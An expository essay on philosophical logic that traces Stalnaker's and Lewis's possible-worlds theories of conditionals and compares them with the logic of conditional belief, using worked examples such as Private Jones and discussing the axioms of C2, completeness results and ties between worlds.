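# From the Conditionals of Stalnaker and Lewis to the Logic of Conditional Belief

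## Conditionals, beliefs and possible worlds

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, then C", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. English has two main kinds. An indicative conditional, such as "if the match is dry, it will light", treats the antecedent as an open possibility. A counterfactual conditional, such as "if the match had been dry, it would have lit", is about what would have been the case, and speakers mostly use it when they think the antecedent is false. Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973) explain conditionals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Roughly, a conditional is true if C holds in the worlds most like the actual one among those where A holds. Stalnaker meant his theory to cover both kinds of conditional, while Lewis meant his to cover only counterfactuals, which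 he wrote as A □→ C.

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists later built a logic of conditional belief, which describes what an agent believes on the supposition that A. The formula B^A C means that the agent believes C given A. Its definition is similar to the one for conditionals. The agent believes C given A if C holds in the worlds that the agent considers most plausible among those where A holds.

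### Why "if" is not the material conditional

In the simplest theory, the truth of a conditional depends only on whether its two parts are true. "If A, then C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. Logicians call this the material conditional and write it A ⊃ C, which amounts to "not A, or C". Philo of Megara proposed it in antiquity, and Frege in 1879 and Whitehead and Russell in 1910 made it central to modern logic. It works well in mathematical proofs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* notes, though Frege granted that it misses some ordinary uses of "if". Students in their first logic course do not usually find it obviously correct, according to the same encyclopedia's *Indicative Conditionals*.

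The problem arises when A is false. Stalnaker imagined a true-or-false opinion survey with the statement "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." By the truth table, a respondent who firmly believes that China will stay out can answer "true" for that reason alone, an inference Stalnaker dismissed as an obvious non sequitur. His example is an indicative conditional, so the problem is not limited to counterfactuals.

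The material conditional fits counterfactuals even less well. Their antecedents are typically false, so nearly all of them would come out true, as the American philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950. If I never struck the match, it would be true both that it would have lit if I had struck it and that it would not have lit. No other truth table could help, because someone may know whether the baseball player Willie Mays played in the American League, and whether he hit four hundred, without knowing whether he would have hit four hundred if he had played there.

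Reading "if" as ⊃ also gives the wrong result when someone denies a conditional. A ⊃ C is false only if A is true, so anyone who rejects "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" would thereby affirm that God exists.

A natural repair is to consider possible worlds other than the actual one. In 1912 the logician C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) proposed that "if A, then C" requires the material conditional to hold necessarily, in every world that counts as possible. This strict conditional is not true just because A happens to be false. But like the material conditional, it permits strengthening the antecedent, which is the inference from "if A, then C" to "if A and D, then C" for any D. If C holds in every world where A holds, then it also holds in every world where A and D both hold.

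Ordinary speakers do not accept strengthening the antecedent, the inference from "if A, then C" to "if A and B, then C". Veltman, in *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*, gives the example of a cup of coffee that would have tasted better with sugar. It does not follow that the coffee would have tasted better with sugar and diesel oil. When we ask about sugar, we think of worlds much like our own in which somebody adds a spoonful, and nobody adds diesel oil in any of them. The longer antecedent makes us consider worlds less like our own, where what held in the closer worlds may fail. Stalnaker captured this with a function that selects one closest world, and Lewis with nested spheres of worlds. The same example applies to belief, since I can believe that the coffee tastes good given that it contains sugar without believing that it tastes good given that it contains sugar and diesel oil.

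Stalnaker noticed that if we give up strengthening, we also have to give up transitivity, the rule that lets us chain conditionals together. Nobody doubts "if A and D, then A". Transitivity would let us combine this with "if A, then C" to get "if A and D, then C", which is strengthening again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent revival of the strict conditional, whose defenders hold that context decides which worlds count. On this view, mentioning diesel makes diesel worlds count, and the remark about sugar is then no longer true as a strict conditional. They conclude that strengthening only seems to fail, because the set of worlds that count changed partway through the argument. Stalnaker and Lewis instead build this shift into the meaning of "if", and their account is the one that matters for the comparison with belief.

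### Propositions and beliefs as sets of worlds

Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are. Lewis argued that to believe in them is only to believe, as everyone does, that there are ways things might have been. Stalnaker replied in *Possible Worlds* that the concept, as Lewis develops it, involves more than that. The logic does not depend on settling this disagreement, because it requires only a set of points, at each of which every sentence of the language is either true or false.

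A proposition is then the set of worlds where a sentence is true. "A and C" corresponds to the worlds in both the set for A and the set for C, "A or C" to the worlds in at least one of them, and "not A" to the worlds outside the set for A. One proposition entails another when the first set lies inside the second. This account is coarse because two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, however different their wording. Board (2002) includes a rule to this effect in the axiom system for belief revision in *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology*, and notes that it excludes what psychologists call framing effects, where the wording of news changes how people respond to it.

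Possible worlds can also represent beliefs. At any time an agent treats certain worlds as live, meaning that for all she believes, any of them might be the actual one. She believes a proposition if it is true in all her live worlds. Bonanno (2026) adopts this definition in *Supposing and learning*. If A is true in some live worlds and false in others, she has no opinion about A. The fewer live worlds she has, the more she believes, but she must have at least one, since with none she would believe every proposition, including contradictions. Her beliefs can be false because the actual world need not be among her live worlds.

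The definition describes an idealised believer. If A and A ⊃ C are both true in all her live worlds, then so is C. By the same reasoning, she believes every logical consequence of what she believes, which no human being does.

If A is true in some of the agent's live worlds, she can form beliefs given A by setting aside the worlds where A is false and checking whether C holds in the rest. If A is false in all of them, no worlds remain, so "C holds in every remaining world" is trivially true for any C. Board compares this problem to one with Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, which also cannot be applied when the evidence contradicts what the agent already believed.

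The solution is to rank the worlds that are not live as well. In Board's models, each agent has an order of plausibility over worlds, and her live worlds are the most plausible ones. Given A, she turns to the most plausible worlds where A is true, even if she had ruled them all out before. Counterfactuals raise much the same difficulty, because their antecedents are typically false in the actual world, just as the antecedents of the hard conditional beliefs are false in every live world. In both cases we need an order to determine which worlds to consider instead.

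### Axioms, soundness and completeness

To compare two logics, we need to know which formulas are always true in each. One of the two ways to find out is to prove formulas in an axiom system. An axiom system consists of axioms, which are the formulas we start from, and inference rules, by which we derive formulas from other formulas. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last formula in a proof is a theorem.

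The other way is to examine models. A model is a set of worlds with an order on it and truth conditions for every formula. A formula is valid for a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class.

An axiom system is sound if all its theorems are valid, and complete if all valid formulas are theorems. Board observes that provability is easier to understand than validity but harder to use. Once a logician has proved a system sound and complete, they can show that a formula is a theorem by showing that it is valid, and vice versa. Stalnaker's theory had soundness and completeness results from the start, which he and Richmond Thomason proved for an axiom system named C2.

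The formula B^A A, which means that given A, the agent believes A, is valid in Board's models because the most plausible worlds where A is true are worlds where A is true. To prove soundness, one checks each axiom in this way and then confirms that the rules never lead from valid formulas to an invalid one. Completeness is usually harder to prove. The standard method is to take any formula whose negation the system cannot prove and build a model in which that formula is true at some world.

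A model with three worlds is enough to show that strengthening the antecedent is invalid. In the actual world the coffee is black, in the next closest it is sweet and pleasant, and in the furthest it contains sugar and diesel oil. The coffee is pleasant in the closest world where it contains sugar, but not in the closest world where it contains both sugar and diesel oil. So no axiom system that is sound for models of this kind can prove the principle.

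We can use the same tools to compare conditionals and beliefs. Suppose we replace □→ with conditional belief throughout an axiom system for counterfactuals, and the result is sound and complete for models of belief. Then counterfactuals and conditional beliefs share a logic, although the order of worlds represents similarity for counterfactuals and plausibility for beliefs. A counterfactual and the corresponding conditional belief may still differ in truth value, because different orders can obey the same axioms.

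### Private Jones

Stalnaker published a story in 1998 that illustrates this disagreement, and Bonanno quotes it at length. The narrator believes that General Smith is a shrewd judge of character, that the general sends only brave men into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward, meaning that he would run away under fire. These beliefs imply that the general will not send Jones into battle.

A shorter version, close to the one that Girlando, Negri and colleagues, in *Conditional Beliefs*, use, leaves out the general. The army sends only brave men. An observer believes this, and also believes that Jones is a coward and that the army did not send him to battle. Four worlds are enough to describe the case:

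| World | Jones's character | Did the army send him? | Under fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | coward | no | no battle for him |
| w2 | brave | yes | stands firm |
| w3 | coward | yes | runs away |
| w4 | brave | no | no battle for him |

The four-world model is this text's own illustration, not Stalnaker's. "The army sent Jones" is the set {w2, w3}, and "Jones is a coward" is the set {w1, w3}. The army's rule holds in every world except w3, where the army sent a coward to battle. The observer's only live world is w1. We assume that the observer is right, so w1 is also the actual world.

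Now suppose the observer learns from a reliable source that the army did send Jones. The observer's resulting beliefs about him are beliefs given A, where A is "the army sent Jones". This differs from the question of what would have happened if the army had sent him, given that in fact it did not. The answer to that question is a counterfactual that is true at w1.

Both questions concern w2 and w3, the only worlds where the army sent him. Compared with w1, w2 keeps the army's rule but changes Jones's character, while w3 keeps his character but breaks the rule. The response to the news depends on which of the two worlds the observer finds more plausible, and the counterfactual depends on which is judged closer to w1. The definitions don't require these judgments to agree, and Stalnaker answers the two questions differently. Bonanno thinks the story depends on the difference between supposing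 something and learning it, which would place the division within conditional belief itself.

The material conditional answers neither question. The army did not send Jones in w1, so "the army sent him ⊃ he stood firm" and "the army sent him ⊃ he ran away" are both true there, and the observer believes both. Girlando and colleagues conclude that using the material conditional can even lead to a contradiction. If the news would lead the observer to stop believing that Jones is a coward, we might try to express this by denying that the observer believes "the army sent him ⊃ he is a coward". But the observer currently believes that Jones is a coward, and therefore believes every material conditional with that consequent, so our denial contradicts the story. We avoid the contradiction if we instead deny that the observer believes Jones is a coward *given* that the army sent him.

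The historical claim that the theory of conditionals anticipated the logic of conditional belief has some initial support. Stalnaker arrived at his truth conditions after asking how a person decides whether to believe a conditional, and he described a possible world as "the ontological analogue of a stock of hypothetical beliefs". Girlando and colleagues present their models of belief as generalising Lewis's spheres to several agents. Board also saw a close resemblance between his models and those of Lewis's conditional logic, but he judged the axioms of the two subjects to be "very different". If Board is right about the axioms, the claim is considerably overstated, because Stalnaker and Lewis anticipated the models of conditional belief but not its logic.

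## Stalnaker's 1968 theory and its selected world

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker wanted to find the logic of "if". He also wanted to explain why the facts and the logic together can leave the truth value of a counterfactual open, and how anyone can have evidence about events that never happened. He started from the more practical question of how a person decides whether to believe a conditional.

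### The survey question and Ramsey's footnote

Stalnaker asked this about his survey statement on China, Vietnam and nuclear weapons. After dismissing the truth-table answer, he turned to critics who thought the truth table left out a connection between the two parts of a conditional. On their view, the respondent should mark "true" only if China's entry would cause or logically imply the use of nuclear weapons.

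Stalnaker replied by imagining a different respondent. She is sure that the United States will use nuclear weapons in any case, because the president is belligerent and hawks in Congress are pressing for it. She has no opinion about what China will do and doesn't think it matters much. She believes the survey statement, although she sees no connection between its two parts. A conditional can therefore be true without such a connection.

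Stalnaker took his own answer from a footnote in Frank Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript that R. B. Braithwaite prepared for publication after Ramsey's death. Ramsey imagined two people arguing about "if p, will q?" when both are unsure whether p is true. He described them as "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then debating q on that basis. He added that they are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p, a remark that later inspired theories of the probability of conditionals, including one by Stalnaker. In his view, these degrees of belief are void if p turns out to be false, and the question means nothing to someone already certain that p is false, except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

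A respondent with no opinion about whether China will enter the war can follow this procedure directly. She supposes that it does and asks herself whether the United States will use nuclear weapons. If she thinks that China's entry would cause their use, she also accepts the consequent, because a rational person accepts the consequences of her beliefs. If she already expects their use for domestic reasons, the supposition gives her no reason to change her mind. She marks "true" either way, so the procedure explains why a connection sometimes matters even though it doesn't require one.

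Stalnaker then extended the procedure to people who have an opinion about the antecedent. Someone who already believes it has nothing to add, and accepts the conditional if she accepts the consequent. If she believes the antecedent is false, adding it to her beliefs would produce a contradiction, so she must first give up or change the beliefs that conflict with it, making only the adjustments that consistency requires, and then consider the consequent. There are usually several ways to do this. A respondent who thought that China would stay out because its leaders fear a wider war could suppose that they are less afraid, or that they are afraid and enter anyway. Stalnaker set this difficulty aside for later. Philosophers now call the procedure the Ramsey test, and some of them turned it into a strict equivalence between accepting a conditional and having a conditional belief.

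Ramsey did not quite propose the test named after him. According to Sisti, in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, Roderick Chisholm was the first to cite the footnote in a work on conditionals, in 1946, and he used it to analyse counterfactuals. Later readers concentrated on the footnote's opening sentence and concluded that Ramsey had no account of counterfactuals. Sisti finds one in the closing remark about laws and in a note Ramsey wrote in 1928. On this account, "if p had happened, q would have happened" is acceptable when p and some further facts r, which the speaker usually leaves unstated, lead to q by a law.

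Ramsey's example was a man who attended a meeting and wonders whether he would have gone for a walk if there had been no meeting. If we hold fixed that he likes exercise and that the secretary is careful about sending notices, he would have gone for a walk. If we instead hold fixed that he received a notice, he would not have gone. Ramsey allowed that both conditionals could be acceptable, given different choices of r. Sisti therefore has a good case that Ramsey had thought about counterfactuals, but the extension is still Stalnaker's. Ramsey moved from degrees of belief to laws once the antecedent was known to be false, while Stalnaker used a single procedure for open, accepted and rejected antecedents.

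### From belief to truth

The extended procedure is a way to decide whether to believe a conditional, and people with different beliefs will get different results from it. Stalnaker wanted a conditional to express a proposition that depends only on the propositions expressed by its two parts, so its truth value should not in general depend on anyone's attitude to those propositions. He criticised the philosopher Nicholas Rescher for discussing the whole subject in terms of justified belief, which he thought concerned the use of a concept and not its meaning.

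He therefore replaced each part of the procedure with a counterpart that involves no believer. He replaced the stock of hypothetical beliefs with a possible world, its "ontological analogue", and the minimal change of belief with a minimal difference between worlds. "If A, then C" is true if C is true in a world where A is true and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world". Belief explains the form of these truth conditions but doesn't appear in them.

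The analogy is imperfect in one respect that matters for the logic, because a stock of beliefs can leave questions open that a possible world must settle. A respondent who supposes that China enters the war may have no idea what the United States will do. She then believes neither "if China enters, the United States will use nuclear weapons" nor "if China enters, the United States will not use nuclear weapons". In a single selected world, however, the United States either uses nuclear weapons or does not, so one of the two conditionals must be true. Stalnaker and Lewis later disagreed about this principle, which is called conditional excluded middle.

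Once a conditional's truth no longer depends on what the speaker believes, a speaker may say something true about the actual world without knowing it. If I assert a conditional whose antecedent is true, I have said that its consequent is true in the actual world. If the antecedent is false, I have said something about another world, even if I believed the antecedent. This raises the problem of how I can find out about that other world when I can gather evidence only in this one.

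Stalnaker's example is an employee who wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The selected world has the same history as ours until yesterday, and the boss has the same habits and dispositions. The employee can learn more about that world by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in, or by watching the boss respond to someone else's request. This evidence is relevant because we define the selected world partly by what is true in ours, but it is not decisive.

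### The selection function and its order

To make the theory precise, Stalnaker used the models that Saul Kripke had developed for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. A model contains a set of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds are possible relative to which. Every world is possible relative to itself. Stalnaker added an absurd world, written λ, only to handle conditionals with impossible antecedents. Every sentence is true in λ, including contradictions, and λ is not possible relative to any other world.

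Stalnaker added a selection function f, which takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a world f(A, w). The conditional, which he wrote A > C, is true at w if C is true in f(A, w). He used > for both indicatives and counterfactuals. He thought that grammatical mood tends to show something about the speaker's attitude without changing the proposition expressed, although in 1975 he gave a fuller account of what is special about indicatives.

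The function must satisfy four conditions:

1. A is true in f(A, w).
2. f(A, w) is the absurd world only if A is true in no world that is possible relative to w.
3. If A is true in w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
4. If A is true in f(D, w), and D is true in f(A, w), then f(A, w) and f(D, w) are the same world.

Condition 1 makes "if snow is white, snow is white" true. Condition 2 prevents a possible antecedent from leading to a contradiction. Condition 3 is centring, which means that no other world resembles w as much as w itself does. Condition 4, which is less obvious, prevents the function from treating one world as closer than another for one antecedent and further away for a different one.

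Conditions 3 and 4, together with the other two, yield a total order of the worlds. Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss (2026), in *Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic*, define the order by comparing worlds in pairs. If x and y are worlds possible relative to w, the proposition {x, y} is true in just those two worlds. The function must select one of them, and we call that one closer to w.

We still have to check that these comparisons are consistent. Suppose the function selects x for a proposition P, and a narrower proposition Q is also true in x. Then Q is true in the world selected for P, and P is true in the world selected for Q because Q entails P. By condition 4 the two selected worlds are the same, so narrowing a proposition without excluding its selected world doesn't change the selection.

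Suppose that x is closer than y, and y is closer than z. Then the function must select x for {x, y, z}. If it selected z, it would also have to select z for {y, z}, but it selects y there. If it selected y, it would also have to select y for {x, y}, but it selects x there. Because it selects x for {x, y, z}, it must also select x for {x, z}, so x is closer than z, as an order requires. By Condition 3, the function selects w for every pair that contains w, so w comes first in the order.

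Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss (2026), in *Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable*, also prove that every non-empty set of possible worlds has a closest member. This is the limit assumption, and Stalnaker's models satisfy it because the function always has to select something. Conversely, given an order with w first, no ties and a closest member in every non-empty set, we can define f(A, w) as the closest world where A is true.

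The four worlds of the Jones story illustrate this. The army sent Jones to battle only in w2, where he is brave and stands firm, and in w3, where he is a coward and runs away. Suppose that all four worlds are possible relative to the actual world, w1, and that their order from closest to furthest is w1, w4, w3, w2.

To evaluate "if the army had sent Jones, he would have run away", we go through this order until we reach a world where the army sent him. The army did not send him in w1 or w4 but did in w3, so f("the army sent Jones", w1) = w3. Jones runs away in w3, so the counterfactual is true at w1. The army also sent him in w2, but the function does not select w2 because it is further from w1 than w3 is.

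### Necessity from "if"

Stalnaker defined necessity using the conditional. "A is necessary", written □A, is short for ¬A > A, or "if A is false, then A is true". This conditional is true only if A is true in the world selected for ¬A. Since ¬A must also be true in that world, it can only be the absurd world, which the function selects only if ¬A is impossible, by condition 2. "A is possible", written ◇A, is short for ¬(A > ¬A).

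The definition should agree with the usual meaning of necessity, which is truth in every world that is possible relative to w. Mandelkern (2018), in *The case of the missing 'If'*, found that the 1968 conditions guarantee this in one direction only. Consider two worlds, each possible only relative to itself, with A true in the first and false in the second. A is true in every world that is possible relative to the first, so it should be necessary there. But the four conditions allow the function to select the second world for ¬A from the first. A is false in the second world, so ¬A > A is false in the first, and A does not count as necessary there.

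Mandelkern repairs this by changing "only if" in condition 2 to "if and only if", so that the absurd world is always selected when the antecedent is true in no possible world. Stalnaker and Thomason had already avoided the problem in their 1970 paper by requiring the selected world to be possible relative to w unless it is the absurd world. The gap was therefore a slip in the informal presentation, and the definition of necessity still works.

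### The axioms of C2

Stalnaker's system C2 has seven axioms, which hold for any sentences A, C and D:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | every tautology | The truths of ordinary propositional logic hold. |
| a2 | □(A ⊃ C) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □C) | If A ⊃ C and A are both necessary, so is C. |
| a3 | □(A ⊃ C) ⊃ (A > C) | If A ⊃ C is necessary, "if A, C" is true. |
| a4 | ◇A ⊃ ((A > C) ⊃ ¬(A > ¬C)) | If A is possible, "if A, C" and "if A, not C" are not both true. |
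| a5 | (A > (C ∨ D)) ⊃ ((A > C) ∨ (A > D)) | If "if A, C or D" is true, so is "if A, C" or "if A, D". |
| a6 | (A > C) ⊃ (A ⊃ C) | A true conditional never has a true antecedent and a false consequent. |
| a7 | ((A > D) ∧ (D > A)) ⊃ ((A > C) ⊃ (D > C)) | If A and D each hold given the other, whatever holds given A holds given D. |

The two rules are modus ponens, which takes us from A and A ⊃ C to C, and necessitation, which takes us from a theorem A to □A.

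Several axioms reflect features of the selection function. Axiom a7 restates condition 4, and a6 follows from condition 3, because the function selects the actual world when the antecedent is true. Axiom a5 depends on the function selecting a single world, since "C or D" is true in a world only if C is true there or D is.

Axioms a3 and a6 make Stalnaker's conditional weaker than the strict conditional and stronger than the material one. His conditional also fits the way people contradict conditionals. Stalnaker observed that we contradict "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by keeping the antecedent and denying the consequent, saying that if Kennedy were alive we would be in it.

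A less welcome result is that a conditional is true whenever its antecedent and consequent are both true, even if they are unrelated. This follows from centring, because when the antecedent is true the function selects the actual world, where the consequent is also true.

### Three inferences that fail

The strict and material conditionals both permit transitivity, strengthening the antecedent and contraposition. C2 permits none of them.

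Stalnaker's counterexample to transitivity was about J. Edgar Hoover, then the director of the FBI. Its premises are that if Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist today, and that if he were a communist today, he would be a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor. The first premise is about a world where Hoover grew up in Russia. The second is about a much closer world, where he is an American official who has become a communist. He is a traitor in the second world, but that is no reason to think he is one in the first.

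The Jones model gives a starker failure of transitivity. With the order w1, w4, w3, w2, it is true at w1 that if the army had sent Jones, he would have been a coward, since the function selects w3. It is also true at w1 that if Jones is a coward, the army did not send him, since the function selects w1. Transitivity would then imply that if the army had sent Jones, it would not have sent him.

Strengthening fails because a longer antecedent can select a different world, as with the diesel oil in the coffee. In Stalnaker's own example, a match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it.

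Contraposition is the inference from "if A, then C" to "if not C, then not A". Stalnaker's example uses an indicative conditional. Someone may believe that if the United States halts the bombing, North Vietnam will not agree to negotiate, because North Vietnam wants a complete withdrawal of troops. The same person would reject the contrapositive, that if North Vietnam agrees to negotiate, the United States will not have halted the bombing, because they think North Vietnam would negotiate only after a halt in the bombing and much else.

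Stalnaker thought this might also help with a puzzle about evidence. "All ravens are black" seems equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so anything that is neither black nor a raven should support the claim about ravens. If laws of nature are generalisations of the conditional >, the two sentences are not equivalent, and the puzzle does not arise.

Some related inferences remain valid. From A > C and ¬C we can infer ¬A, because if A were true, the function would select the actual world, where C is false. From A > C, C > D and A we can infer D, because A and therefore C are true in the actual world, so the function selects that world for both conditionals. The three invalid inferences fail only when the function selects different worlds for their conditionals.

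### How complete is C2?

Stalnaker and Thomason's completeness proof for C2 is correct for their models, but it depends on what the selection function takes as input. Kocurek, in *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?*, points out that their proofs use functions that take formulas. In the 1968 paper, Stalnaker speaks of propositions but uses the same letters for them as for sentences, so it is unclear which version he meant. The difference matters when there are infinitely many worlds, because some sets of worlds then correspond to no formula.

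If the function takes every set of worlds as an input, C2 still proves every valid formula. But it lacks a stronger kind of completeness, which requires that whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite set, can be proved from them. Kocurek's counterexample uses infinitely many sentences p1, p2, p3 and so on. Its premises are that each sentence is possible and that, for every n, if pn or pn+1 were true, pn would be false. Together, the premises describe an endless sequence of closer and closer worlds.

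No selection function can make all these premises true at once. The function would have to select a world for the proposition that at least one of the sentences is true, and some pn would be true in that world. By the narrowing argument above, it would select the same world for "pn or pn+1", but the premises require pn to be false there. But any finite set of the premises is consistent, and a proof can use only finitely many, so no proof can derive a contradiction from them.

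The problem is worse when the language contains the quantifiers "all" and "some". Kocurek and colleagues first showed that the quantified system of Stalnaker and Thomason misses a formula that is valid when the selection function takes propositions as inputs. They then proved that no axiom system could capture all the valid formulas. They used the order of worlds to represent the order of the natural numbers, so that each sentence of arithmetic corresponds to a formula that is valid exactly when the sentence is true. An axiom system that captured all the valid formulas would therefore yield all the truths of arithmetic, which no axiom system does.

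The sentential system C2 is enough for the comparison with conditional belief, and the original claim about valid formulas holds for it. But "the logic of Stalnaker's conditional" refers to more than one logic, depending on the language and on what the selection function selects from.

### The pragmatic problem

C2 describes what all acceptable selection functions have in common, but it does not determine which one is right for a given conversation. Stalnaker called choosing among them the pragmatic problem of counterfactuals. In the Jones model, condition 3 requires w1 to come first, and the other three worlds can follow in any of six orders. Jones would have run away in the three orders that put w3 before w2, and he would have stood firm in the three that put w2 before w3. All six orders satisfy every axiom of C2, and the facts about w1 are the same in each.

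Stalnaker said that the selected world should do "the least violence to the correct description and explanation of the actual world". He admitted that this was vague, but hoped that the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction, which tried to separate natural predicates from artificial ones, might eventually supply better criteria for ordering worlds.

*Handout Lecture 7* (Parent and van der Torre, 2016) mentions measuring how close two worlds are by counting the basic sentences on which they disagree. If the basic sentences are "Jones is a coward" and "the army sent Jones", then w3 differs from w1 on one and w2 differs from w1 on both, so w3 is closer to w1. If we add "Jones runs away" as a third, w2 and w3 each differ from w1 on two sentences, a tie that Stalnaker's function does not permit. The result depends on which sentences we treat as basic, so we would still need a way to choose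 them.

Stalnaker left the choice of selection function to context. He compared conditionals to sentences with "all", whose truth depends on which things the speaker is talking about. "All" has the same meaning in each case, and speakers usually understand each other without listing them. He argued that "if" likewise has one meaning, even though the selection function varies with context.

The same problem came up at the start of his argument, when the survey respondent had to decide which beliefs to give up to suppose that China enters the war. She can decide by asking which beliefs she is least willing to abandon, and another respondent may reasonably decide differently. But two people who disagree about whether Jones would have run away cannot each use their own order, because then they would be asserting different propositions and would not disagree.

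## Lewis's spheres and his family of logics

Stalnaker's selection function must select one world for every possible antecedent, even when several worlds seem equally close. Lewis wanted a theory of counterfactuals that allows ties and still works if there are closer and closer worlds without end. Like Stalnaker, he used closeness to the actual world to determine which worlds matter, but he represented it with nested sets of worlds, which he called spheres.

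### The variably strict conditional

Lewis began with sequences of counterfactuals that no single strict conditional can account for. One, in *Philosophical Papers, Volume II*, is about duty: if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued; if you had shirked yours too, harm would have ensued; but if someone else had also gone well beyond the call of duty, all would again have been well. These can all be true together. But if the first were a strict conditional, it would require that no harm ensue in any relevant world where I shirk my duty, including those where you shirk yours too.

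Each sentence in the sequence still looks like a strict conditional over some set of worlds, and the sets grow as the antecedents become more far-fetched. Lewis therefore called the counterfactual variably strict. I should ignore worlds with a different law of gravity when I ask what would happen if I let go of my pen, but I have to consider them when I ask what would happen if the planets travelled in spirals.

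A system of spheres around a world w is a collection of sets of worlds, nested so that of any two spheres, one lies inside the other. Every world in a sphere is closer to w than any world outside it. The worlds that belong to at least one sphere are the worlds within reach of w. If we call a world where A is true an A-world, then A □→ B is true at w in two cases:

1. No sphere around w contains an A-world.
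2. Some sphere around w contains an A-world, and A ⊃ B is true throughout that sphere.

Case 1 makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. Lewis accepted this even for the claim that if there were a decision procedure for logic, which is impossible, there would be a sixth regular solid. He doubted that anyone would confidently deny such a sentence, and he left its irrelevance for the theory of conversation to explain.

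In case 2, one suitable sphere is enough. Larger spheres may contain A-worlds where B is false, but those worlds are further away than the A-worlds in the suitable sphere.

In the Jones story, suppose we measure closeness by the two basic sentences "Jones is a coward" and "the army sent Jones". Then w3 and w4 each differ from w1 on one sentence, and w2 differs on both. The spheres around w1 are therefore {w1}, {w1, w3, w4} and the set of all four worlds. To evaluate "if the army had sent Jones, he would have run away", we look for a sphere that contains a world where the army sent him. The sphere {w1} does not, but {w1, w3, w4} contains w3, where he runs away. The army did not send him in w1 or w4, so the material conditional holds throughout this sphere and the counterfactual is true. He stands firm in w2, but w2 is outside this sphere and so does not affect the result.

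Lewis also gave an equivalent definition in terms of comparative possibility. A is more possible than B, written A ≺ B, if some sphere contains an A-world but no B-world. The conditional A □→ B is then true if A is impossible or if "A and B" is more possible than "A and not B". In the example, the middle sphere contains a world where the army sent Jones and he ran away, but only the largest sphere contains one where the army sent him and he did not run away.

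The two definitions agree because they require the same kind of sphere. If a sphere contains an A-world and A ⊃ B holds throughout it, then that A-world is also a B-world, and the sphere contains no world where A is true and B false. The converse follows as directly. We can also define comparative possibility from the counterfactual by saying that A ≺ B holds when A is possible and "if A or B had been true, A would have been true and B false" is true.

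### Ties and conditional excluded middle

The antecedent "the army sent Jones or he was brave" is true in w2, w3 and w4. The smallest sphere that contains any of these worlds is {w1, w3, w4}, so w3 and w4 tie as the closest. Jones is a coward in w3 and brave in w4, so it is false that he would have been brave and false that he would not have been brave. This is a counterexample to conditional excluded middle, the principle that (A □→ B) ∨ (A □→ ¬B) is always true.

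English speakers often hear "if A or B, then C" as two conditionals, one for each alternative, which could make this example harder to judge. We can avoid this problem by using the antecedent "if Jones had not been a coward whom the army kept at home", which is true in the same three worlds.

Lewis's example compares the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. Lewis saw no reason to assume that some fact about their lives favours either answer to whether, had they been compatriots, both would have been French or both Italian. If the closest worlds where both are French are exactly as close as the closest worlds where both are Italian, his theory makes "they would have been French" and "they would have been Italian" both false, while "they would have been French or Italian" is true. This also violates axiom a5 of C2, which lets us distribute a conditional over "or".

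Lewis admitted that his verdicts sound worse in English than in symbols. To deny that the composers would have been French if they had been compatriots, we naturally say, "If they had been compatriots, they would not have been French," but that sentence is also false in Lewis's theory. Stalnaker can explain why English has no separate way to deny the whole conditional. When his theory selects a single world, denying the conditional amounts to denying its consequent.

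Lewis replied that English does have a way, using "might". We can contradict "they would not have been French" by replying that they might have been. He defined "if A had been so, B might have been so" as ¬(A □→ ¬B), which requires some of the closest A-worlds to be B-worlds, provided there are closest ones. In Stalnaker's theory, which selects a single world, this definition would make "might" and "would" equivalent for every possible antecedent. Lewis therefore thought Stalnaker needed a different account of "might" and doubted he could easily find one.

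Stalnaker later offered an account of "might" conditionals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* describes. He took "if John had been invited, he might have come" to mean that, for all we know, John would have come if invited. On this view "might" applies to the whole conditional. According to the encyclopedia, neither his account nor Lewis's can handle a consequent that mixes "would" and "might", such as "he would have had a drink and he might have liked it", where "might" applies to only one part.

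Stalnaker responded to the tie itself by arguing that "closest" is vague. Context may leave several selection functions equally acceptable, and some select a world with two French composers while others select a world with two Italians. Using Bas van Fraassen's method, he counted a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable function, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. "They would have been French" is then neither true nor false. But "either they would have been French or they would not have been French" is true, because each acceptable function makes one half true, though not always the same half.

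Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, proved that if there are finitely many worlds, a counterfactual whose antecedent and consequent contain no counterfactuals is true given a tie between worlds exactly when it is true however we break the tie. Stalnaker and Lewis can therefore agree about which of these simple counterfactuals are true. They still disagree about whether the others are false or indeterminate, and about negations and disjunctions of counterfactuals, so their logics remain different. Ties are less controversial for belief, where an agent may have no opinion about which of two worlds is more plausible.

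### The line longer than an inch

Lewis also rejected the limit assumption, that whenever an antecedent is possible, there are closest worlds where it is true. For example, a line that is exactly one inch long could have been longer. For any world where it is longer, there is another where it exceeds an inch by only half as much, and that world seems closer to ours. We can repeat this forever, so there is no closest world where the line is longer than an inch.

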